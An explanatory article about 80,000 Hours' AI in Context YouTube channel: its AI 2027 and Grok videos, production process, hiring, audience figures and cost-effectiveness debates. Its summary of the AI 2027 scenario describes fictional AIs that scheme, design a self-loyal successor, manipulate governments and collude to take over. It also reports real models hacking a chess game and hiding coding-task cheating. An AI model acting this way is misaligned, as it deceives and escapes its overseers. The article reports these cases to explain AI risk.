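# AI in Context: 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel and video as a way to communicate AI risk

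## What AI in Context is and why 80,000 Hours turned to video

AI in Context is a YouTube channel about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours launched it in July 2025 with Aric Floyd as presenter, and runs Instagram and TikTok accounts alongside it. The channel's first long video, Floyd's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025), came out on 9 July. It retells AI 2027, a forecast in story form in which superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, arrives within about three years. By early 2026 the video had passed 10 million views.

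80,000 Hours comes out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and act on them. The charity ranks the world's most pressing problems and helps people find careers that address them, partly through a public job board. For over a decade it did this through articles, newsletters and podcasts that its staff call "extremely lengthy". The newsletter had more than 500,000 subscribers when it carried *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, which introduced the AI 2027 video, but these readers had already signed up for career advice.

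On 20 March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Niel Bowerman, 2025) announced that the charity would focus new effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. Its older material would stay online. The charity thought the leading companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that this posed significant risks which little work had gone into reducing. One of its priorities for the year was to tell people why and how they could help. The change has since extended to its podcast, an older format, which it now promotes as a show about artificial intelligence.

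Some people in the movement disliked this. One critic wrote that the charity's comparison of causes had been the core of effective altruism, and that it was now in effect declaring the analysis finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organizations have always had to choose an intermediate goal in order to do good. Chana Messinger, the charity's Head of Video, has conceded that the switch is a loss for cause-neutral effective altruism, but she thinks it is right for the world. In October 2026, in a comment she marked as personal, she wrote, "I think I might die, because we don't have control of AI." For someone who believes that, it would be too slow to wait for the public to find a careers website.

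The charity had previously made two explainer videos of about ten minutes each, one on risks from advanced AI and one on catastrophic pandemics. Phoebe Brooks, a writer and director, devised both, adapted the scripts from the charity's long articles on the two problems, and revised them with staff and outside experts. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez narrated them. The charity reasoned that many people who would value its research found it hard to take in as text, and that advertising a video to new audiences cost about a hundredth as much per hour of attention as advertising an article, or a tenth including production costs. But the audience came largely from paid advertising. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site where the charity reports on its work, pointed out that the AI video had 1.1 million views and only 500 likes. At that point the staff thought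 it only somewhat likely that they would ever make videos regularly.

Brooks stayed on for AI in Context. She directed and produced the new video and wrote it with Floyd, who appears on camera. Messinger was executive producer. They adapted someone else's story and dropped the earlier format of summarizing the charity's own articles.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The story was three months old. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 through a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a forecast that got many things wrong but correctly anticipated $100 million training runs, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and models that reason step by step in text. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard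 of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer to rewrite the material in a more engaging style, and in *Introducing AI 2027* he disclaims any credit for the forecast itself. 80,000 Hours therefore started with a forecast that a popular writer had already turned into a narrative.

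In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents mainly to speed up AI research, and each generation helps to build the next. In 2026, Agent-1 speeds up the company's research by 50%. Agent-2, which never stops learning, follows in January 2027, and a month later Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agent-3, ready in March, writes software better than the best engineers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. With 300,000 copies working at fifty times human speed, the company makes a year of progress every week. But training has given Agent-4 goals that nobody intended, a problem researchers call misalignment. It treats human safety as an annoying constraint and starts to design a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence of this but no proof, and the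 story leaks to the press. A committee of ten executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

AI 2027 has two endings from this point. In the race ending, which it presents as the more plausible, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-5 talks its way into the government and the military, conspires with its Chinese counterpart, and helps broker a peace treaty that hands both countries over to a single joint AI. Humanity dies out because it is in the way. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four against carrying on. Outside researchers come in, the company shuts Agent-4 down, and the team rebuilds from older systems whose reasoning people can read. By 2028 they have an AI much smarter than any human that does what they want. Disease and poverty recede, but the ten people on the committee keep control of the system.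 Rodriguez and Cox summarise the endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

Neither ending was a recommendation. The same team later published its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the plan that July and quoted Larsen calling the present course a "really scary status quo".

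### The video

Floyd begins with the scenario's own first claim, that superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the rest of the introduction, as automatically transcribed in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, is about credentials. It covers Kokotajlo's record of early and correct predictions, followed by clips to show that a politician in Washington and the world's most cited computer scientist had taken notice. Floyd then reveals the ending, saying that the report predicts human extinction "unless we make different choices".

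All this takes 75 seconds, according to the chapter list that Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* reproduces from the video's description. The next two and a half minutes cover the real world of summer 2025. Floyd distinguishes narrow AI tools from the general intelligence that a handful of companies are trying to build, and explains that these companies have mostly added more data and more chips to the same basic design. The scenario then takes up about 22 of the video's roughly 35 minutes.

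The video is staged as a board game, with physical pieces representing abstractions. Floyd uses blocks to show the computing power behind GPT-3 and GPT-4, and says he doesn't have enough of them for Agent-0, which he puts at a hundred times GPT-4. (The figures in *AI 2027* work out to fifty times.) At the committee's vote, he asks viewers to pause the video and decide what they would do if they were on the committee. He also reminds them that they have an overview of the story that people inside it lack. A member of the public living through these events would know almost nothing about them, because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself.

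Four sidebars, lasting just under five minutes in total, interrupt the plot. One explains feedback loops with the example of March 2020, when COVID-19 infections doubled every few days and went from hundreds to millions within weeks. Another covers "chain of thought", the written reasoning that lets people monitor a model, and why a company might replace it with something faster that people can't read. In a third, Floyd says the deceptive AI is among the best-grounded parts of the story, since real systems have already hacked a chess game to win it, or cheated on coding tasks and then learned to hide it. The longest describes how training can reward a model for appearing to behave well. The sidebars are the parts of the video that come closest to making an argument, which critics later complained it lacks.

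After both endings, Floyd says he thinks it very unlikely that events will go exactly as the scenario describes, and he presents people who disagree with it. One considers the slowdown ending a fantasy because aligning the AI is too easy. Another thinks the public would never accept either ending unless democracy had already collapsed. A skeptic recalls hearing for 12 to 15 years that AGI was close, and expects it to take at least another decade. Others expect slower progress from automated research to superintelligence, and one guesses 2031.

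Floyd sums up by saying that none of the experts doubts a wild future is coming, and that they differ only over whether today's kindergartners will finish college first. That fits the people who argued about dates, but the first two objections concern how hard alignment is and what voters will tolerate. A viewer could come away thinking that the experts disagree only about timing.

His three takeaways are that AGI could be here soon, that by default nobody should expect to be ready for it, and that it is as much a matter of geopolitics, jobs and power as of technology. He is most troubled that even the good ending leaves most of the world's resources with fewer than a dozen people, while the public is losing its leverage to demand transparency. An interviewee adds that companies should not be allowed to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe and democratically accountable,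 but admits that no single country can achieve this by passing a law.

The requests to viewers at home are gentler. Floyd says people can worry about AI a great deal "and maybe do something about it", rather than having to choose between enthusiasm and dismissal. He asks them to learn more, watch for a moment when their skills match what the world needs, talk to family and friends, and share the video with a skeptical friend or a member of Congress. The video's description lists courses, jobs and volunteer openings.

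### Why begin with a story

In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd (2025) announced the channel and explained their reasons for it. Many people began to think about AI when ChatGPT appeared and, in their view, needed to catch up on the longer trend it was part of. They believed that many thoughtful people, neither experts nor indifferent, had been following AI lightly and were not sure what to make of it. These people could already choose among several frameworks: that AI is all hype, that the real trouble lies in a few present-day ethical issues, or that AI should come as fast as possible. Messinger and Floyd thought they had a framework that explained events better.

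Nobody had heard of the channel, and the team suspected that a video called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" (a risk to humanity's survival) would depend on trust they had not yet earned. A compelling story gives people a reason to keep watching even if they don't know the presenter or share the presenter's views. The AI 2027 story had also already spread well beyond effective altruism, and it gave the team a chance to introduce the public to people who had worried about these dangers for years.

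They wanted the video to convey four claims:

- superintelligence is plausible;
- it might come soon;
- it might settle much of how the coming years and decades go;
- it is not on track to go well.

The four claims don't mention a date, OpenBrain, stolen weights or a committee of ten, so they would still hold if every detail of the scenario turned out to be false. They also describe a problem without proposing a response, which may be one reason the closing appeal is so vague.

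A commenter on the EA Forum questioned this logic. Their intuition was close to the opposite, that a specific set of empirical predictions, such as this story, should require more trust in the presenter than an abstract model whose assumptions and alternative explanations are in plain view. The objection has some merit, because each extra detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, and viewers who cannot inspect the assumptions have to trust the forecaster. Someone replied only, "Empirically, I think they were right", referring to the team.

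But the two sides were talking about different kinds of trust. Messinger and Floyd meant what gets a stranger to start a video and keep watching, while the commenter was asking what gets a stranger to believe it. Millions of views are good evidence that people will watch, but almost none that they believe what they hear. The video's introduction gives the commenter some support, since Floyd spends so much of it on Kokotajlo's track record and famous readers, which supplied credibility the channel lacked.

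Messinger also wrote in a later comment that a video's value depends partly on whether people leave with a memorable overall sense of what it was about, and that this might take a good story. A reader on the forum LessWrong who had already read AI 2027 reported that the text had not moved them the way the video did.

The team's second long video was about the 2025 incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok posted pro-Nazi messages. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, their post about the video, includes "Story matters" among the hypotheses they set out to test. They also wanted to know whether they could write a story themselves, without starting from one by experts and Scott Alexander, and whether their arguments were too deep for YouTube or too shallow for the people whose judgment they trusted.

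## How the videos are made, who watches them and what jobs the work creates

The AI 2027 video took about nine weeks to make, and the MechaHitler video took about eleven. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Messinger (2025) estimated that staff spent roughly 450 hours on the first video, and she assumed the same for the second without asking her colleagues again. For the first video, that is about 50 hours a week, or slightly more than one full-time job, excluding the hired crew.

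### From topic to launch

After a launch, the team rests for up to two weeks and then starts looking for the next topic. It keeps a running document of dozens of possible subjects, along with papers and odd facts it would like to include in a video. The staff prefer stories with room for technical points over pure explainers. They chose the Grok incident because it was both grim and funny, many people had heard of it, and it let them explain jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), loss of control, and the race between AI companies. For each of the best ideas, they sketch titles, an opening hook and the main beats, and write down the arguments for and against making the video. They needed to do almost none of this for the AI 2027 video because the story already existed.

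Scripting takes three to four weeks and limits how many videos the team can make. Messinger wrote in a forum comment that a script has to bring together the structure, the larger narrative, the takeaways and an emotional arc. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers all comment on drafts. She thinks shorter videos would not save much of this work, because a story needs a certain length and only the editing clearly grows with running time. The team rewrote its first two scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voiceover.

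The main shoot lasts two or three days. The team rents a studio and hires a director of photography, a lighting technician, a sound operator and assistants. For the MechaHitler video, it used a large industrial space in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought props from Amazon. Most interviews happen separately, by video call.

The video launches about four and a half weeks after the shoot ends. A single round of editing can produce more than 200 comments, from notes like "this cut feels fast" to questions about whether to reshoot a whole section. The editors work on separate versions at the same time for colleagues' notes, the graphics artists and outside reviewers. Meanwhile, other staff get sign-off from the technical advisers, build a web page for the video, write a newsletter and make short clips for other platforms. The team tries to launch midweek, ideally on a Wednesday, because the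 days after a launch are busy.

### Titles and thumbnails

A thumbnail is the still image that people see before they decide whether to click. YouTube lets a channel give one video several thumbnails, shows them to different viewers and reports how each one does. AI in Context launches each video with a few candidates and eventually makes dozens, most of them after launch. The team believes it made at least two of the winning thumbnails for its first three videos after launch. It once tried to pick winners in advance with paid advertisements, but the results did not correlate well with how the thumbnails did on YouTube.

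Each thumbnail test runs for about six hours. YouTube updates the figures roughly every half hour, and at the channel's usual rate of views they often change a lot between the third and sixth hours, then settle. Someone monitors the figures almost continuously for the first few days. The designers make more thumbnails like any that are doing well, or try something very different if none are. They usually change titles at a different time so they can tell which change made the difference.

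The team drops a thumbnail that is clearly failing without waiting for statistical significance, so these tests are better for finding a good image than for learning general rules. Its modest findings are that large text works, graphs do surprisingly well, and Floyd's face helps only sometimes. When views are low, the team may stop testing for a while and leave the best thumbnail up while YouTube's recommendation system searches for an audience.

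### Ten million views

The team expected the AI 2027 video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. A reader on the EA Forum counted 178,000 on the third day. By the time 80,000 Hours advertised for more contractors, the video had more than three million views and the channel had more than 100,000 subscribers. The team reported six million views when it launched the MechaHitler video in October 2025, and more than ten million when it launched its third video in March 2026.

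The fullest figures are in Messinger's retrospective of 24 December 2025. (Her table dates the view counts to December 2024, evidently a slip, since the channel did not exist then.)

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 July 2025 | 2 October 2025 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Subscribers gained | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
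| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The charity's newsletter gave the first video an initial audience that most new channels lack. But even if all 500,000 recipients had watched it once, they would account for less than 6% of the views by December. Messinger noticed that the share of people who clicked on the video rose over time, which suggests that the people YouTube recommended it to were more interested than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter.

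Viewers watched an average of 29% of the video, so a typical view ended long before either ending of the scenario. Messinger had asked the chatbot Claude for a benchmark, and it rated 40 to 50% as solid for long videos, which seemed to her far too high. The charity's two earlier explainers, each about ten minutes long, had averaged 23% and 35%. This video was more than three times as long and held people for a similar share of its length, which is a better result than the percentage suggests.

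Much less is known about who these people are. Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what anyone did. Reaching a particular audience had not been a priority. In an earlier comment she called the work so far "product validation", meaning that the team first wanted to find out whether it could make good videos at all. She did have anecdotes. The musician Jacob Collier's channel subscribed, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sent good feedback, and two people in a Slack group said the AI 2027 video was the one thing they would recommend to a friend about AI risk. These are people the team would notice, so little can be inferred from them about the millions of other viewers.

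### The MechaHitler video as a test

When the team released its second video, it said that the first might have been "lightning in a bottle" and that it expected a huge regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary result follows an extreme one. It wanted to test the value of a story, whether high production values make a video stand out on YouTube, and whether 35 to 40 minutes is a good length. It also hoped to find the right balance of seriousness and levity. If the video did well, the team would look for ways to make more videos, faster or in parallel, and might start a second channel.

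The second video, on MechaHitler, drew fewer views than the first, but the drop was smaller than the team had feared. By December it had 30% of the first video's views, after half as long online. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) put it above three million views by March. Messinger concluded that the success of the AI 2027 video had not been a one-off, and that seems right. The team had found its own subject and written its own story, and still reached more than fifty times the audience it had once thought optimistic. It did, however, start with the subscribers that the first video had brought.

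The second video was a weaker test of the separate hypotheses because it was another long, expensive-looking story with the same presenter and director. Its success cannot show which of these features mattered. A cheap video, or a ten-minute one, would have been more informative.

Messinger offered three guesses about why the second video did less well: people shared it less in group chats and on social media, its story "trails off" in the second half, and a channel's second video is less of a novelty. The figures on sharing fit the first guess, but sharing directly explains little of the gap. It brought about 356,000 views to the first video (4% of 8.9 million) and about 30,000 to the second (1.1% of 2.7 million), a difference of about 326,000 in a gap of more than six million. Sharing could account for more of the gap only if early visitors from outside YouTube prompted the site to recommend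 the video to others.

The second guess fits the data less well, because viewers were more likely to click on the MechaHitler video and watched a larger share of it. One reader converted the percentages into about 10 minutes per view for AI 2027 and 13.5 for MechaHitler. But dividing the watch hours by the views gives a little over nine minutes for both, so the MechaHitler video's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

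Another reader wondered whether YouTube had limited the video's reach because it contained so much Nazi and sexual material. Messinger thought the evidence was mixed. The video had missed YouTube's "hype" leaderboard, a ranking that viewers vote on, despite having enough votes, but nothing else in its statistics looked odd. She saw no jump in views from an endorsement by Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

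The remaining explanation is the topic, AI 2027, which also did unusually well for others. The BBC World Service had an outlier success with it, and a video about it by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan got about eight times her average views. Messinger thinks the topic was probably a major factor, along with Brooks's direction, Floyd's presenting and the constant work on thumbnails. The two videos differ in topic, novelty and timing, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed, or how much was luck.

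### The videos of 2026

The third video came out in March 2026. In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) explained that the first two had only indirectly addressed the message they most wanted to share. This time they wanted to go through at least one complete argument that humanity could lose control of AI and not survive it. They took the argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and adapted the fictional scenario at its center. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. He also spoke to Representative Bill Foster, former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views on the book. The video also covers where the team disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

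It took five months, partly because the team spent longer on the script and chose not to publish over the holidays. Messinger had written that an average of more than three months per video seemed bad to her, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. To speed things up, the team planned to have Floyd, Brooks and an outside scriptwriter work on three scripts in parallel.

The fourth video came out in about June 2026 and covers the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. The team presents the events as a test of whether anything holds AI makers accountable, and concludes that OpenAI's checks on power did not work very well. The video uses the board game again, this time to act out the boardroom struggle. For one stop-motion sequence, Sage Bergerson, the team's operations associate, spent two minutes ducking under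 the table and coming back up to move one tile at a time. Several former board members and executives whom the team approached did not give interviews.

At that point the channel was 11 months old, and the team said its first three videos had more than 16 million views combined. Since the AI 2027 video had over ten million and the MechaHitler video over three million, the third must have had between one million and about three million. It probably did about as well as the second, even though its argument was more demanding. One forum reader had worried that it was too technical for the general public.

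### Working on the videos

80,000 Hours gives three reasons to work in video in *Expression of interest*, its standing call for contractors: people increasingly spend their time online watching video, many of the people it wants to reach learn mainly this way, and far too few people are talking about advanced AI. For each hour of staff time, the public watched about 3,100 hours of the channel's first video and about 930 hours of its MechaHitler video. Very few jobs offer a ratio like that, but it is harder to determine how much an hour of viewing is worth, and someone joining a new channel could not count on the same luck.

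Writers are the scarcest workers. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for an operational partner to Floyd, describes the number of excellent scripts the team can produce as the "main bottleneck". A scriptwriter on this channel has to understand a technical argument well enough to simplify it correctly and know when a viewer would click away. According to the charity's *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team* (2026), a call for a part-time writing partner, the writer should be able to tell why a section is boring, for example because it explains a mechanism before the audience has any reason to care about it.

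The team has also had more trouble than it expected finding good thumbnail designers, and has tried both freelancers and the charity's own designers. It hired another editor and an animator on contract for the third video. The credits give some idea of how the work has grown. The MechaHitler video won a 2026 Webby, an award for internet work, in a category decided by public vote. The Webby Awards' *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* (2026) lists four people: Brooks, Messinger, Floyd and the editor Daniel Recinto. 80,000 Hours credits twelve people for the Altman video, including two production designers, six people in graphics and animation, and Brooks as writer, director and editor.

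Floyd learned to work on camera as an actor, but Messinger attributes much of his success as a presenter to how well he knows the subject. He has formed his own opinions about it, and she thinks viewers notice. He also writes much of what he says, and a five-hour interview with Soares would be difficult for someone who had only memorized a script. Applicants for supporting roles, by contrast, don't need to know about AI risk when they start, as long as they can learn quickly.

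The permanent team is tiny. It doubled to four in the months before March 2026, when Brooks and Bergerson joined Messinger and Floyd, out of 50 staff at the charity. A round-up of vacancies by Koehler (2026) and a later posting for a senior hire, 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), give the terms of that spring's openings:

| Role | Terms | Pay | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational partner to Floyd | Full time, Berkeley | $125,000–145,000 | 26 May |
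| Writing partner to Floyd | 3–4 hours a day, 3–4 weeks a quarter | $30–60 an hour | 25 May |
| Executive assistant to Floyd | Part time | $40–80 an hour | 25 May |
| Senior video operations | Full time, Bay Area or London preferred | $151,000–196,000 in the Bay Area | 15 June |

The first three roles overlap. If the charity found an operational partner, it was much less likely to fill the other two, so the whole round may have created two full-time jobs. Most of the work was organizational. The team responded to its shortage of scripts largely by relieving Floyd of other tasks, and it offered an executive assistant a higher hourly rate than a writer. The senior role included plans for a second channel, a community space for viewers and distribution on the Chinese platforms Bilibili and WeChat.

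The call for contractors has no deadline and covers editors, scriptwriters, videographers and producers. Contractors need to be available for at least ten hours in most weeks and close to full time around a shoot or launch, which would be hard to combine with another regular job. 80,000 Hours prefers people who already know AI safety, current YouTube trends and the channel's style. It accepts a writing background in place of scriptwriting experience.

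People can also start by making their own videos. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, announced plans for a paid fellowship in which twenty creators would work on AI safety full time and in person for three months, using any format they liked. It named AI in Context as one of its models. The Frame Fellowship had a group of creators by March 2026, and the AI in Context team praised them when it launched its third video. Established YouTubers have other sources of funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has an accelerator that funds creators to make videos about AI, according to *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, a list of projects in the field. The campaign group Control AI has supported existing channels, including the popular science show SciShow.

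De Santis (2026) announced six roles at 80,000 Hours in August 2026. Three were in headhunting, which finds candidates for other organizations, and three were on the charity's podcast. None was for AI in Context. One of the podcast roles was for a producer to research interviews, edit episodes and work on titles and thumbnails, with a salary of £93,000 to £113,000 in London. The charity hoped to hear from people in the media who wanted to move into communicating about AI.

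## What an hour of viewing costs and what it may be worth

The AI 2027 video cost 80,000 Hours about $160,000 including staff time, and by December 2025 people had watched it for 1.4 million hours. That comes to 11 cents per hour watched. Messinger put the MechaHitler video at 39 cents, though the totals in her retrospective, $174,000 and 419,000 hours, give about 42. A reader of 80,000 Hours' review of its recent work divided the charity's whole budget by the hours people spent with its content and got $18 an hour for 2024. This comparison favors the videos because the budget also pays for career advice and a job board, and the charity doesn't count time spent on those.

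Most of the cost is staff time, and how to price it is partly a choice. Both totals include about $110,000 for an estimated 450 hours of work, or $244 an hour. Floyd had earlier given an outside evaluator a figure of about $75,200 for staff time on the first video, which put the total at $126,000 and would lower the cost per watch hour to 9 cents.

Luck makes a bigger difference. Before the second video came out, Messinger agreed with a forum reader that one hit was a poor basis for predicting the channel's future, and that video then cost roughly four times as much per hour of viewing as the first. The third video took longer to produce. If it needed twice the staff time of the second and drew the same total viewing time, an hour would have cost about 68 cents. A funder considering another video should probably expect 40 to 70 cents an hour and treat 11 cents as lucky.

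### Compared with an hour of reading

All of these prices are low, so the harder question is what an hour of viewing is worth. Messinger compared it with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are much less likely than readers to be the people the charity is looking for, and they are probably paying less attention, but most of them would never have found the charity by themselves. She concluded that a watch hour could reasonably be valued at anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour.

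The AI 2027 video therefore cost between 34 cents and $34 for the equivalent of one hour's reading, and the MechaHitler video between $1.25 and $125. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), people spent about 157,000 hours on its written content in 2024. At that rate, the AI 2027 video was worth three more years of reading on the generous estimate and eleven more days on the harsh one.

Messinger wrote that even at 1/300, the cost is toward the lower end of the range for programs the charity considers worthwhile. That may be true of a program like one-on-one advising, where an hour is expensive and can change someone's plans. But $34 is about twice the charity's average cost per hour of content, and $125 is seven times that. The videos are clearly a bargain only if the true value is well above the bottom of her range.

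80,000 Hours has some reason to worry that some viewing may be worth little. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorships of YouTubers, and the results on average met or exceeded its expectations. But a later analysis found that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the charity wanted, so it cut them back. The podcast team has a similar doubt about its growth on YouTube, where it thinks listeners may be less engaged than elsewhere.

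### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare AI safety channels with one another. Chen works at Manifund, which funds such videos, and Abramovitch helps to decide where its money goes. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

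The first three terms give the minutes that people actually watched. The other three are scores that the evaluator chooses:

- **Qa** is the quality of the audience. A random member of the world's population scores 1, and someone with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their career, scores higher. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10.
- **Qf** is the fidelity of the message, meaning how important it is and how well it comes across. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. If you would give up two minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
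- **Qm** is how far the evaluator agrees with the message. It runs from 1, for exactly what they want people to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

Dividing the result by the net cost (costs minus any revenue) gives QAVM per dollar. Costs include unpaid work, valued at the rate the creator could have earned.

For the AI 2027 video, multiplying the December figures of 8.9 million views, 34 minutes and 29% gives about 88 million minutes, close to the 84 million that the team's watch hours imply. The Qf score of 0.5 comes from Abramovitch's ratings of the channel, as quoted by another creator, Michaël Trazzi. This example assumes scores of 4 for the audience, which Abramovitch gave the animated channel Rational Animations, and 1 for the message. These scores give the video 176 million QAVM, or about 1,100 per dollar of its $160,000 cost.

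Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300 per dollar. He counted much earlier, when the video had about half as many views, so its result would have been correspondingly lower. The audience and message scores affect the result even more than the date does. An audience score of 2 and a message score of 0.5 would lower it to about 270, while an audience score of 12, which Abramovitch gave Miles's audience, would raise it to 3,300.

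The comparison with advertising is more reliable because it doesn't depend on scores. Abramovitch estimated that a dollar buys about eight minutes of viewing through YouTube advertisements. Paying people the average global income of $6 an hour to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar. A 30-second slot at the 2025 Super Bowl bought about eight, or 24 if the figure is tripled to account for a richer audience. The AI 2027 video got nearly 550 minutes per dollar from people who had chosen to click on it. Even the MechaHitler video got about 145 minutes per dollar.

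### Minutes, views or emails

Michael Dickens, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, objected that counting minutes overrates long videos, because a person's hundredth minute of viewing probably matters far less than the first. He ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36. Miles and Rational Animations were near the bottom, with 7 and 5.

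Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had ever acted because of a video shorter than a minute. He accepted that later minutes are worth somewhat less, but would still rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Drew Spartz, who runs a large AI safety channel, pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. A typical view of the AI 2027 video lasts about nine minutes, more than 20 times as long as a 25-second clip, so the price gap is roughly what one would expect if advertisers valued every minute equally. But advertisers want sales, and someone learning about an idea for the first time may get most of it in the opening minutes.

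The dispute matters little for AI in Context, because the channel does well by both measures. It matters much more to someone choosing between a documentary and a hundred clips.

Trazzi objected to both the data and the scores. He said the estimate of viewing time for his TikTok clips was too low by a factor of ten. Abramovitch answered that Trazzi had sent him only view counts, so he had estimated the rest. Miles calculated in the comments that the analysis had overstated his funding and left out his most popular videos, understating his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least twelve. These errors don't affect the figures for AI in Context, which came from Floyd, but they make its rank among the channels unreliable.

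The scores are even less reliable. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's own YouTube channel an overall quality of 0.2, while Trazzi used the same three factors and arrived at 2.7. Miles's high audience score was based partly on a survey that asked about 50 people, most of them at Mox and a social event, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Abramovitch acknowledged that this favored San Francisco and people close to AI safety. He had invited readers to enter their own scores, and Chen said he trusted the relative rankings more than any estimate of what one QAVM was worth. But if two informed people can differ thirteenfold about the same channel, the rankings also depend mostly on the taste of the person scoring.

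In a follow-up post, Trazzi argued that Abramovitch really cared about what viewers went on to do, and should therefore count actions. His example was "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video released in May 2025 by the small channel Siliconversations. In it, the channel asked viewers to email their political representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. At most 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5%. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understood it, led to many fewer emails. He thought the difference was that Siliconversations devoted the whole video to the request, while other creators usually leave a link in the description.

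Trazzi proposed multiplying views and quality scores by the number of successful actions per view. This is an improvement because it counts things viewers did, such as sending an email, and not just minutes played on a screen. He also saw that counting only immediate actions would favor whatever is easiest to ask for, since an email takes seconds, while a change of career may take years and several videos. The small channel's audience may also have been more committed than a mass audience would be. Totals matter as well as rates, and the AI 2027 video would have produced 2,000 emails if only one view in 4,450 had led to one.

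Outsiders cannot tell whether the video did anything comparable. Trazzi suggested looking for a jump in traffic to the sites the video linked to, but 80,000 Hours has not reported one. Visits to its own website fell in 2025, which it attributed mainly to marketing cuts, and any traffic from the video was not enough to offset them.

Another forum reader wanted a comparison with paying established YouTubers to cover the subject. Judging by ControlAI's experience, this looks like a good way to reach many people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that the videos on the group's own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of SciShow got 1.8 million. Most new channels will probably draw audiences closer to ControlAI's than to AI in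 Context's, and an analysis that covers only well-known channels misses the failures. Spartz told the newspaper that one of his videos had flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and that it then reached ten million views.

### Whether viewers change their minds

The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, has tried to measure persuasion directly. In one study it ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions about threats to humanity before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI. Between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the article or video, became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, and the average was 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to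 20.3%. Videos tended to raise awareness more than articles did.

The group's founder later gave an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22% across its work. Applying this rate to 8.9 million views would give about two million converts at eight cents each, but the surveys do not reliably support that estimate. They had no control group, and people who have just watched a video about extinction can guess what the second questionnaire is meant to measure. With 50 participants, a result of 40% could easily be off by 14 percentage points. The first study also did not test how long the effect lasted, and relied on earlier research suggesting that about half of it tends to persist. Above all, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas YouTube viewers choose what to watch, and most of them leave early.

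Video does not always have an advantage over text. In the group's follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, concern rose by 0.9 points among people who read a Fox News article and by 0.7 among those who watched the video version. Items from The Economist and CNN raised it by 1.5. The study suggested that the source's reputation might explain the difference, which would be a problem for a new channel that relies on the people it interviews for credibility.

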